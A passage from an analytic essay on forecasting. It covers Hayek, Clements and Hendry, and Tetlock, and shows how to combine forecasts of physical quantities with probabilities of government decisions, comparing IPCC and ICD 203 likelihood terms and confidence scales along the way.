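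Forecasts of world population and American nuclear generation were both off by a few percent. If that counts as accurate, the stronger claim is wrong. The Supreme Court model also did better than the base rate over a century in which every justice was replaced.

The weaker claim fits most of the table, with two qualifications. Physical and biological systems also produce surprises, such as new Covid variants and the melting of the Antarctic ice. And some economic relationships, such as the learning curve for solar panels, are stable enough to use, but it is hard to know in advance which ones will last. A forecaster in 1970 had at least as much reason to trust the link between energy use and the economy as a forecaster in 2010 had to trust the learning curve.

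### Patterns without particulars

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument in his 1974 Nobel lecture, but he blamed missing facts instead of changing structure. In the printed version, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1989) holds that the physical sciences advanced fastest where a few variables explain most of what happens. Markets, by contrast, depend on what millions of people know about their own circumstances, and no observer can collect all of that knowledge.

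Hayek borrowed the distinction between "unorganized complexity" and "organized complexity" from the mathematician Warren Weaver. In unorganized complexity, such as the molecules of a gas, a scientist can replace facts about each part with statistics about how often the parts have some property. In organized complexity, the result also depends on how the parts connect, so statistics about the parts aren't enough. The variance formula captures part of this distinction. A correlation of zero corresponds roughly to unorganized complexity, and even a small correlation prevents most of the cancelling.

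Hayek argued that organised systems allow only pattern prediction, which describes the general character of what will happen but not the particular events. He compared it to watching a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result. Nobody can know all that, but a spectator who knows the rules can say what kinds of moves to expect.

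The Inevitable Policy Response illustrates the main weakness of Hayek's idea. Its broad thesis was a pattern prediction that came true but was too vague to help an investor. Hayek insisted that pattern predictions can be disproved. He said, for example, that his theory of unemployment would be disproved if wages rose generally, with a constant money supply, and no unemployment followed. Yet he also told his audience that large-scale unemployment was bound to return once inflation stopped accelerating, and nobody could score that forecast because he gave neither a figure nor a date.

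*Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on Hayek's method, distinguishes two obstacles that he tended to treat as one. A forecaster may have the right theory but lack the data, or may have an incomplete theory, in which case even perfect data would not be enough. At the end of 2021, Federal Reserve officials mostly lacked data, namely the coming year's inflation. Hudson and Jorgenson had nearly the right energy prices for 2000, but their model left out improvements in technology.

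Hayek underestimated how well forecasters can predict individual events without knowing the particulars. A trader can predict tomorrow's Federal Reserve decision without knowing what each committee member is thinking, because the members have usually hinted at it. Past rulings give a useful probability for a single Supreme Court case. Hayek's theory does not obviously account for a forecast that is right 70% of the time.

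### Shifts in the average

In *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, Clements and Hendry (2008) define forecast failure as accuracy significantly worse than a model's past performance led people to expect. Forecasts of something erratic, such as next month's share prices, may always be poor without failing in this sense.

They argue that forecasts fail mainly because of one kind of structural break, a change in the average level of a variable, and they demonstrated this with a simulated economy of two variables. They first changed all the parameters that determine how the variables move from one period to the next, by 30 to 100 times the usual random error, but kept the long-run averages the same. The data looked almost exactly as before. Then they shifted only the averages, by three times the usual error, and the data changed dramatically.

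A shift in the average causes such large forecast errors because most economic models assume that variables return to their long-run levels. After the shift, the model keeps predicting a return to the old level, repeating the same error. Other faults matter less. For example, a model that omits something important will on average forecast about as well as it fits past data, provided nothing changes.

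Clements and Hendry's real example is a model of British M1, a measure of the money people hold in cash and current accounts. The model had worked for almost a decade when, in 1984, a change in the law led to interest-paying current accounts, which gave people a reason to keep more money in them. The model predicted that M1, adjusted for inflation, would fall, but it had its fastest rise on record. Almost every outcome was outside the model's 95% range. When they rewrote the model so that it forecast from recent changes and no longer assumed a return to the old level, the bias disappeared. As with the Montreal Protocol and Hansen's 1988 scenarios, a forecast of an aggregate quantity failed because it left out an institutional response.

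Adapting in this way makes forecasts less precise when there has been no break. In a study of Norwegian data, the central bank's model did best over twelve quarters and a simple rule based on recent changes did worst. But when the researchers split the same twelve quarters into three periods and made new forecasts at the start of each, the simple rule did best.

Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, distinguishes bad luck from a shift in the average. The roll of a fair die is unpredictable, but its odds are known. A forecaster can also allow for quantities that occasionally take extreme values. But during the 2008 financial crisis, investment managers complained of several extreme events in succession, all in the same direction. Such a run is rare when the events are independent but normal when the average has shifted. A standard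 statistical model of American GDP kept predicting growth while output was falling, and so did a Bank of England model when economists later tested it on the crisis. GDP is a total over millions of people and firms, but their individual shocks did not cancel out because the crisis hit them all together.

Hendry's theory explains several of the worst forecasts of totals. Forecasters of American energy use missed the break that came with the oil shocks. After energy use levelled off in the mid-2000s, official forecasters kept projecting growth, which is the repeated error his theory predicts. But forecasters of Chinese births, the US carbon price and Chinese coal plants made the opposite mistake. They predicted a break that either didn't last or never came.

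The theory is also more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them. Clements and Hendry accept that no test on past data can show that a model is about to fail, and say they have offered "understanding, rather than solutions". Their practical advice is about how to stop repeating the error after the break.

*Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, which also uses the M1 example, names structural breaks "rather than limited information" as the key problem, while Hayek thought the key problem was limited information. The Federal Reserve case supports Hayek, since the officials lacked a fact, but the energy case supports the paper, since the analysts had plenty of data about a relationship that was about to end.

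### Slow and fast variables

Robinson's review of the climate scenarios report also challenged the division between physical and social forecasts. The draft report ranked three kinds of knowledge about the distant future: first physical, chemical and biological science, then causal mechanisms in economics, sociology and politics, and last historical patterns in population, economics and technology.

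Robinson objected that many social phenomena, such as religion and marriage, last a very long time, while many physical ones vary from day to day. He doubted that people know more about specific future physical events than about specific social ones. He suggested that a better distinction was the one the ecologist Holling drew between slow and fast variables, both of which exist in nature and in society.

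Parson's team answered that the ranking reflected how well people understand the underlying causes, not how long things last. Scientists can predict the sunlight reaching 60 degrees north in 10,000 years to within 1%, and the team could not think of any claim about society that came close. They kept the ranking in the final version of *Global-Change Scenarios*.

The sunlight example is correct, and it explains why the warming forecasts did well once the emissions were known. Sunlight at a given latitude depends on the Earth's orbit and a few other things, none of which depends on human decisions. But it is the most favourable example in physics. Understanding what causes rain does not allow anyone to say whether it will rain in Oslo on a given day next year. People can know a law well and still be unable to forecast well with it, and the reply addressed only how well the law is known.

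In past forecasts, the lower two ranks of their list are also reversed. Demographers relied mostly on historical patterns and the existing population, and they forecast the world's total population well. Energy modellers relied on economic mechanisms and often did worse than a forecast of no change. Robinson's distinction between slow and faster variables fits these results better, because population changes more slowly than energy use.

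It has limits of its own. A slow variable is only slow relative to the horizon. If something has a 1% chance of changing each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it changes within T years is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ᵀ

which is about 5% over five years, 22% over 25 years and 63% over a century. Robinson's distinction also says nothing about laws, so it cannot explain why forecasters did fairly well on Supreme Court rulings, which are new each time but follow a steady pattern.

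An earlier study by Philip Tetlock had found political experts barely better than chance. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines forecasts of slow political changes that specialists and well-informed generalists made in 1988 and 1997. They estimated the chances that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose these questions because such changes are uncommon but not unheard of, occurring in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years.

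*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* measures accuracy as the chance that a forecaster rated a case where the event happened as more likely than a case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons, the specialists scored 0.97 and the generalists 0.89. Border changes were harder to forecast, and even the five-year forecasts scored only 0.86. So people can forecast some government decisions 25 years ahead.

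This success is partly due to easy questions. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that it was easy to see that Pakistan and North Korea were likelier to get nuclear weapons than Ireland or Iceland. The score measures only whether forecasters put the countries in the right order, so someone could do well with probabilities that were all far too high. The samples were small, and the participants had little time to think.

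In Tetlock's original study, experts had trouble beating the base rate on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. The first two are about institutions and the third is about aggregate quantities, but all three can change within months. Nuclear status, by contrast, usually changes only after years of preparation that specialists can follow, which may be why their advantage over generalists in the later study grew with the forecast horizon. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and accuracy fell faster as the horizon lengthened.

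The specialists' advantage also depended on how events turned out. It grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war.

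## How to state confidence when a forecast mixes the two kinds

A water company may want to know the chance that nitrate from farms will exceed the legal limit in one of its reservoirs by 2035. The answer depends on how fertiliser moves through soil and rivers, which scientists can model fairly well. It also depends on whether the government will restrict fertiliser use, which is harder to predict. The company could not tell from a single probability how much of the uncertainty came from each.

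### Splitting the forecast and combining the parts

A clearer method has four steps:

1. Split the forecast into separate claims, and note which are about a quantity and which are about somebody's decision.
2. List the possible decisions, and give a range or a probability for the quantity under each one.
3. Give each decision a probability, starting from a base rate.
4. Multiply the probability of each decision by the probability of the outcome under that decision, and add the results.

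The decisions on the list must not overlap and must cover every possibility, so "does nothing" usually belongs on it.

Suppose the reservoir has a 90% chance of exceeding the limit if the government does nothing and a 20% chance if it restricts fertiliser. If the chance of a restriction is 50%, the total is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, or 55%.

The forecaster may be unsure about the politics and think that any chance of a restriction from 25% to 75% is defensible.

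| Chance of a restriction | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|
| 25% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 75% | 37.5% |

Errors in the science matter less here. If the 90% could be off by 5 points either way and the 20% by 10, the total would range only from 47.5% to 62.5%.

The headline figure of 55% hides all of this. Three forecasters could reach it for quite different reasons.

| Forecaster | Chance with no restriction | Chance with a restriction | Chance of a restriction | Total | Expected Brier score once the decision is known |
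|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 50% | 55% | 0.125 |
| B | 55% | 55% | Any | 55% | 0.248 |
| C | 60% | 10% | 10% | 55% | 0.225 |

The last column shows the score each forecaster would expect if they could wait for the government's decision before answering. Without waiting, all three expect a score of 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.248. For A, knowing the decision would remove about half of the expected error, so the company should follow the politics closely. For B, it would remove none, so the company would do better to pay for more research on the reservoir. C thinks a restriction would work but doesn't expect one.

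Ranges need more care than single probabilities. Suppose a forecaster's 90% range for a country's coal use in 2040 is 80–100 million tonnes without a phase-out law and 20–40 million with one. Each range has a 5% chance of a miss on each side, and the law has an even chance of passing. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives 50–70 million tonnes, but the outcome has at most a 5% chance of falling there. The forecaster should publish both ranges or, if there is room for only one, 20–100 million tonnes.

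The chance of an outcome if a government acts can also differ from the effect of the action. Governments tend to restrict fertiliser where pollution is already bad, so reservoirs may often exceed the limit after a restriction even if the restriction helps. For its forecast, the water company needs the chance of exceeding the limit if there is a restriction, while a minister deciding whether to impose one needs to know its effect.

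### Finding the inputs

To set the range, forecasters can use methods from expert elicitation, which means interviewing specialists to get their judgements as probabilities. Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, gives the example of asking a colleague how long the drive to the airport will take. The colleague first says 45 minutes at most. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers a 60-minute drive and raises the maximum to 65. Morgan asks for the extremes first and the best guess last, because people who start from a best guess usually set the extremes too close to it.

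His question also excludes major accidents, ice storms and presidential motorcades. The colleague's range therefore applies only if none of these happens, and a traveller who must not miss the flight has to allow for them separately.

Even physicists give ranges that are too narrow. Morgan describes how, for more than two decades, the stated margins of error for the officially recommended speed of light excluded today's best measurement. A forecaster should therefore be sceptical of the range for the quantity as well as the probability of the decision.

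The base rate for a decision depends on which past cases the forecaster counts. Suppose 12 of 40 similar bills became law, which is 30%. With 40 cases, that figure has a typical sampling error of about 7 percentage points. Suppose also that the government had a large majority in 10 of those cases, as it does today, and that 6 of those 10 bills became law. Counting only those 10 gives a base rate of 60%, but from a much smaller sample.

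Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe a disagreement over whether a unique event can have a probability. Many people doubt that it can, while others reply that every event is unique in some way and that its probability depends on which cases the forecaster groups it with. In the reservoir example, a forecaster who can't choose between 30% and 60% should report both. The total is 69% using the 30% estimate and 48% using the 60% estimate.

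### Official terms for likelihood

The IPCC and the American intelligence agencies both have rules for putting uncertainty into words, but their similar-looking terms mean different things. The intelligence agencies follow ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which has since amended it.

| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
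| Virtually certain | Over 99% | – |
| Almost certain | – | 95–99% |
| Extremely likely | Over 95% | – |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 80–95% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 55–80% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | – |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 5–20% |
| Extremely unlikely | Under 5% | – |
| Almost no chance | – | 1–5% |
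| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% | – |

The IPCC's figures are from its 2007 scale, which *Agreeing to disagree* (Swart, Bernstein and colleagues, 2009) reproduces. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) lists the current percentages for five of the terms, and their limits are the same as in 2007.

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" under ICD 203, the American intelligence standard, but not in an IPCC report. The IPCC's terms also overlap, since anything "very likely" is also "likely", whereas ICD 203 divides the scale into seven separate bands. The reservoir's 55% is on the border between two of those bands. Its wider range, from 37.5% to 72.5%, runs from "unlikely" to "likely", so no single term describes it.

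### Confidence as a second scale

Likelihood is how probable an outcome is, while confidence is how good the evidence behind that judgement is. As Friedman, Baker and colleagues point out in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. But a forecaster may put the chance that a government will restrict fertiliser at 50% because they have almost no evidence.

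The IPCC has five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the present rules. Confidence depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far it agrees, and the IPCC expresses it only in words. Before 2010, the levels also had numbers. In the 2007 report, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, so it was easy to mistake for a likelihood.

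A forecaster could use both scales, likelihood and confidence, for the reservoir. If the government does nothing, the reservoir is very likely to exceed the limit (high confidence, because scientists have long records of the water). The government is about as likely as not to act (low confidence, because there are few past cases). A reader can then see which estimate is more likely to change.

According to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*, the IPCC began its seventh assessment in July 2023. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three IPCC special reports from 2018 and 2019, noted that the IPCC's rules for expressing uncertainty had not changed since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied them inconsistently. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a 2026 preprint, still starts from the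 existing framework. It argues that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement that others cannot retrace, and proposes basing them on systematic reviews of what past climate policies achieved. Such reviews would help with the second step of the procedure, estimating the effect of each decision, but not with estimating the chance that a government will make it.

### Natural and social scientists at the IPCC

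Of the IPCC's three working groups, the first covers climate science, the second covers impacts, and the third, which includes many economists and other social scientists, covers ways of cutting emissions. Swart and colleagues examined how each group handled uncertainty in the 2001 report, for which all three had the same guidance.

The first group mostly used likelihoods and the second mostly used levels of confidence. The third largely ignored the guidance, gave ranges from the published research, and explained the assumptions behind them. A word count showed the same split. "Uncertain" appeared about three times as often in the first group's report as in the third's, while "choice" appeared almost three times as often in the third's as in the second's.

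Swart and colleagues think these differences were legitimate. The past determines the future in a natural system, but people have goals, so what they want for 2050 can affect what they do now. Past behaviour is therefore a weaker guide to the future, and readers may take a precise probability to mean that more is known than anyone knows. Three of the four authors had worked for the third group, so they were partly defending their own colleagues' practice.

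They also describe two cases that show what can go wrong when authors merge different kinds of uncertainty. In 2001 the first group's authors calculated a chance of more than 90% that human activity had significantly changed the climate. They had doubts about the models behind the calculation, so they lowered the published wording from "very likely" to "likely". They did not explain the change, which became known only when a researcher studied how they had written the report. Readers could not tell that the published wording combined the calculated probability with the authors' doubts about the models.

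In the other case, a chapter from the third group broke with the group's usual practice and estimated the probability that various technologies would achieve their potential to cut emissions. That probability depends on which policies governments adopt, but nobody had assessed how likely those policies were. The chapter had in effect published a total without doing the third step of the procedure.

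For its 2007 report, the IPCC gave authors six levels of precision to choose from. At the lowest level, used when the direction of change is unclear or the matter can't be predicted, they only describe what the outcome depends on. The higher levels are, in order, a direction, an order of magnitude, a range, a probability and a full probability distribution. This suits a mixed forecast because each part can have its own level. An author might give a full distribution for warming under a given path of emissions, but only list what would influence a government's policy in 2080. Estimating the overall risk still requires combining the parts, and the IPCC tends to leave that to the reader because it divides the work between working groups.

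### Keeping likelihood and confidence in separate sentences

ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is likely" could mean that the attack is very probable, or that the evidence for a moderate probability is good. According to the National Intelligence University (2024), the rule dates from 2013, when Robert Cardillo, a senior intelligence official, responded to complaints from readers in government.

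The university's paper, written in 2019 and released in 2024, found that the rule had not ended the confusion. Agencies used different criteria for high, moderate and low confidence, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports. The paper gives two examples about an invented country called Sylvania. An analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade its neighbour tomorrow, but not with low confidence that it will almost certainly invade, because poor evidence can't justify near certainty. The two scales are therefore separate but not independent, and a forecaster should check that the combination is possible.

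According to the CIA, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment in January 1976 that used two separate scales in two of its main series of reports. Percentages gave the probability of a judgement, and letters showed the analyst's confidence in the source material. The agency later dropped the experiment.

Other parts of ICD 203 get less attention but help more with mixed forecasts. Analysts must state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators that would change their judgement. For the reservoir, the assumption is the government's policy, and being wrong about it would mean the difference between 90% and 20%. A draft law on fertiliser would be one indicator.

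### How readers understand the words

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American military chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30%. In their report to President Kennedy, they said the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. The general who wrote the report later said they had expected people to read the phrase as "not too good".

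On average, people agree fairly well about what some terms mean, but individual readings vary widely. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools earlier studies. In one, the average reading of "likely" was 72%. In another, the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%.

People's interpretations of a probability word can vary much more when the context suggests small risks. Morgan reports that members of a senior committee of scientists advising the US Environmental Protection Agency assigned probabilities to words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied between members by a factor of about 10,000. Some members would call a probability "likely" that others would call "not likely".

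Publishing a table of definitions may not help much. Swart and colleagues cite a study in which participants in the 2003 UN climate summit gave the probability they attached to "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". Those who had read the IPCC's 2001 report, which defined such terms, gave much the same numbers as those who hadn't. The definitions probably do more to keep the authors consistent with each other than to inform readers.

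Intelligence analysts build on one another's reports, and Dhami (2018) warns that a misunderstood word in one report can lead to compound errors in later ones.

Verbal probabilities also make a mixed forecast imprecise. Suppose the reservoir forecaster calls exceeding the limit "very likely" without a restriction and "very unlikely" with one, and gives the restriction a "roughly even chance". A reader who looked up every term in ICD 203 could still calculate an overall probability anywhere from 39% to 61%. The forecaster should therefore calculate with numbers, even if the summary uses words.

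### Whether political forecasts deserve precise numbers

People often object that giving exact percentages overstates what anyone knows about politics. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a standard textbook on intelligence, asked what separates a 6 in 10 chance from a 7 in 10 chance except greater conviction.

Friedman and colleagues tested whether exact percentages carry information that vaguer expressions lose. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made for the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2015, on 380 questions about topics such as elections, nuclear tests and economic growth. They replaced each percentage with the midpoint of the band that a vaguer expression would cover, then recalculated the Brier scores. The scores got worse, so the extra detail was meaningful.

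| Rounded to | Number of bands | Average rise in Brier score, all forecasters | Average rise, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 terms | 7 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Low, medium or high confidence | 3 | 11.8% | 236% |
| Phrases such as "we judge" | 2 | 31.4% | 562% |

The very large increases for superforecasters arise because their scores were so low before rounding. Someone who says 98% and is right scores 0.0004. Rounding to three bands turns 98% into 83%, which scores 0.028, or 70 times as much. Superforecasters' median increases were smaller, at 55% for three bands and 142% for two.

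The loss did not depend on region or topic. Education and skill with numbers did not predict who could make fine distinctions, but an hour's training in probability and working in a team both helped. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision can be justified, but that vague categories discard the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters.

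For forecasters in general, using ICD 203's seven terms reduced accuracy only slightly, raising the Brier score by less than 1%, or about 0.001 on a typical score of 0.15. Confidence levels, which analysts sometimes use in place of probabilities, did much worse. A 2017 American intelligence report on Russian interference in the 2016 election included a chart of likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgements. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell from this how probable each agency thought the claim was.

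Rounding also has a small benefit because it makes overconfident forecasts less extreme. When Friedman and colleagues rounded the most extreme forecasts of ordinary participants to seven equal bands, scores worsened on average but improved slightly at the median.

The study's main limitation is that participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so it does not show whether a precise probability for a decision ten years away would contain any information.

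### Where there may be no experts

Morgan agrees with Friedman and colleagues that words alone are not enough to state confidence, but he is more doubtful about who can supply the numbers. He notes that people can know a lot about a subject without being able to predict it. He thinks that the more an outcome depends on individual and social behaviour, the more a researcher should ask whether anyone has the expertise to predict it.

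The record of forecasting decisions partly supports both sides. People have done well on questions that resolved within a year and on a few slow political changes, but badly on laws several years away. Morgan's warning therefore applies most strongly to distant decisions, which Friedman and colleagues could not test. A forecaster can check whether anyone has beaten a simple rule on similar questions over a similar period. If nobody has, the forecaster's probability for the decision should stay close to the base rate and be stated with low confidence.

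Morgan also generally prefers to show each expert's answer instead of an average. Suppose five experts put the chance of a fertiliser restriction at 10%, 15%, 20%, 80% and 85%. The average is 42%, which none of them believes, and it hides a split that probably reflects two different views of the government. But combined forecasts have beaten most individual ones on Covid deaths and in forecasting tournaments. The forecaster can use the average to calculate the total and publish the individual answers beside it.

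Some researchers would give no probability for the decision. Swart and colleagues took this position in the dispute over emissions, though they would accept rough levels of plausibility. Responding to such views in general, Friedman and colleagues argue that nobody can support a risky decision without believing it is likely enough to succeed, so people who refuse to state a probability only hide the one they are relying on.

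That reply is mostly right, but a decision-maker often doesn't need an exact figure. Suppose the water company will build a treatment plant if the chance of exceeding the limit is above 50%. If *a* is the chance of a restriction, the total chance of exceeding it is 0.9 − 0.7*a*, which equals 0.5 when *a* is about 0.57. So the company only has to judge whether the chance of a restriction is above or below about 57%. Robust decision making uses the same idea on a much larger scale. Someone who won't make even that judgment can still say that the total is between 20% and 90%, but that range is too wide to be much use.

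A range for a probability can also confuse people, since the government will either restrict fertiliser or not. Friedman and colleagues point out that someone who thinks every chance from 25% to 75% is equally plausible should bet as if the chance were 50%. The range is still worth publishing because it shows how far the forecast could move as the forecaster learns more.

### An overconfident forecast, rewritten

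The Inevitable Policy Response predicted that China would stop building new coal plants after 2025, taking for granted that the government would choose the cheapest option. The version below gives the government's decision its own probability.

It uses only facts the consortium had in March 2021. The 210 GW then under development would be about 42 GW a year if developers spread it over five years. The probabilities are illustrative.

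> There is about a 16% chance that developers in China will start building less than 5 GW of coal power in 2026. This depends mainly on whether the central government bans new construction by the end of 2025. The chance of a ban is about 15%, though estimates from 5% to 30% are defensible and would put the overall chance between 9% and 28%. With a ban, the chance of less than 5 GW is 80% rather than 100%, because the government might exempt some projects. Without a ban, it is 5%, and developers will probably start 15–60 GW (80% range). Confidence in that range is moderate, because many projects are already under development. Confidence in the chance of a ban is low, because few governments with so many planned plants have stopped building them. An order to provinces to stop issuing permits would raise the chance of a ban, and new payments to coal plants for standing by as a reserve would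 lower it.

Anyone writing this now knows how the original turned out. A forecaster who found the cost argument persuasive in 2021 might have put the chance of a ban at 50%, but the total would still be only 43%, because exemptions could let some projects go ahead.

The rewritten forecast is also easy to score. Developers started 25.4 GW in the first half of 2026 alone, so the event did not happen. The 16% forecast scores 0.03 and the 43% forecast scores 0.18. The original forecast gave no probability, but if "will" meant certainty, it scores 1, the worst possible score.
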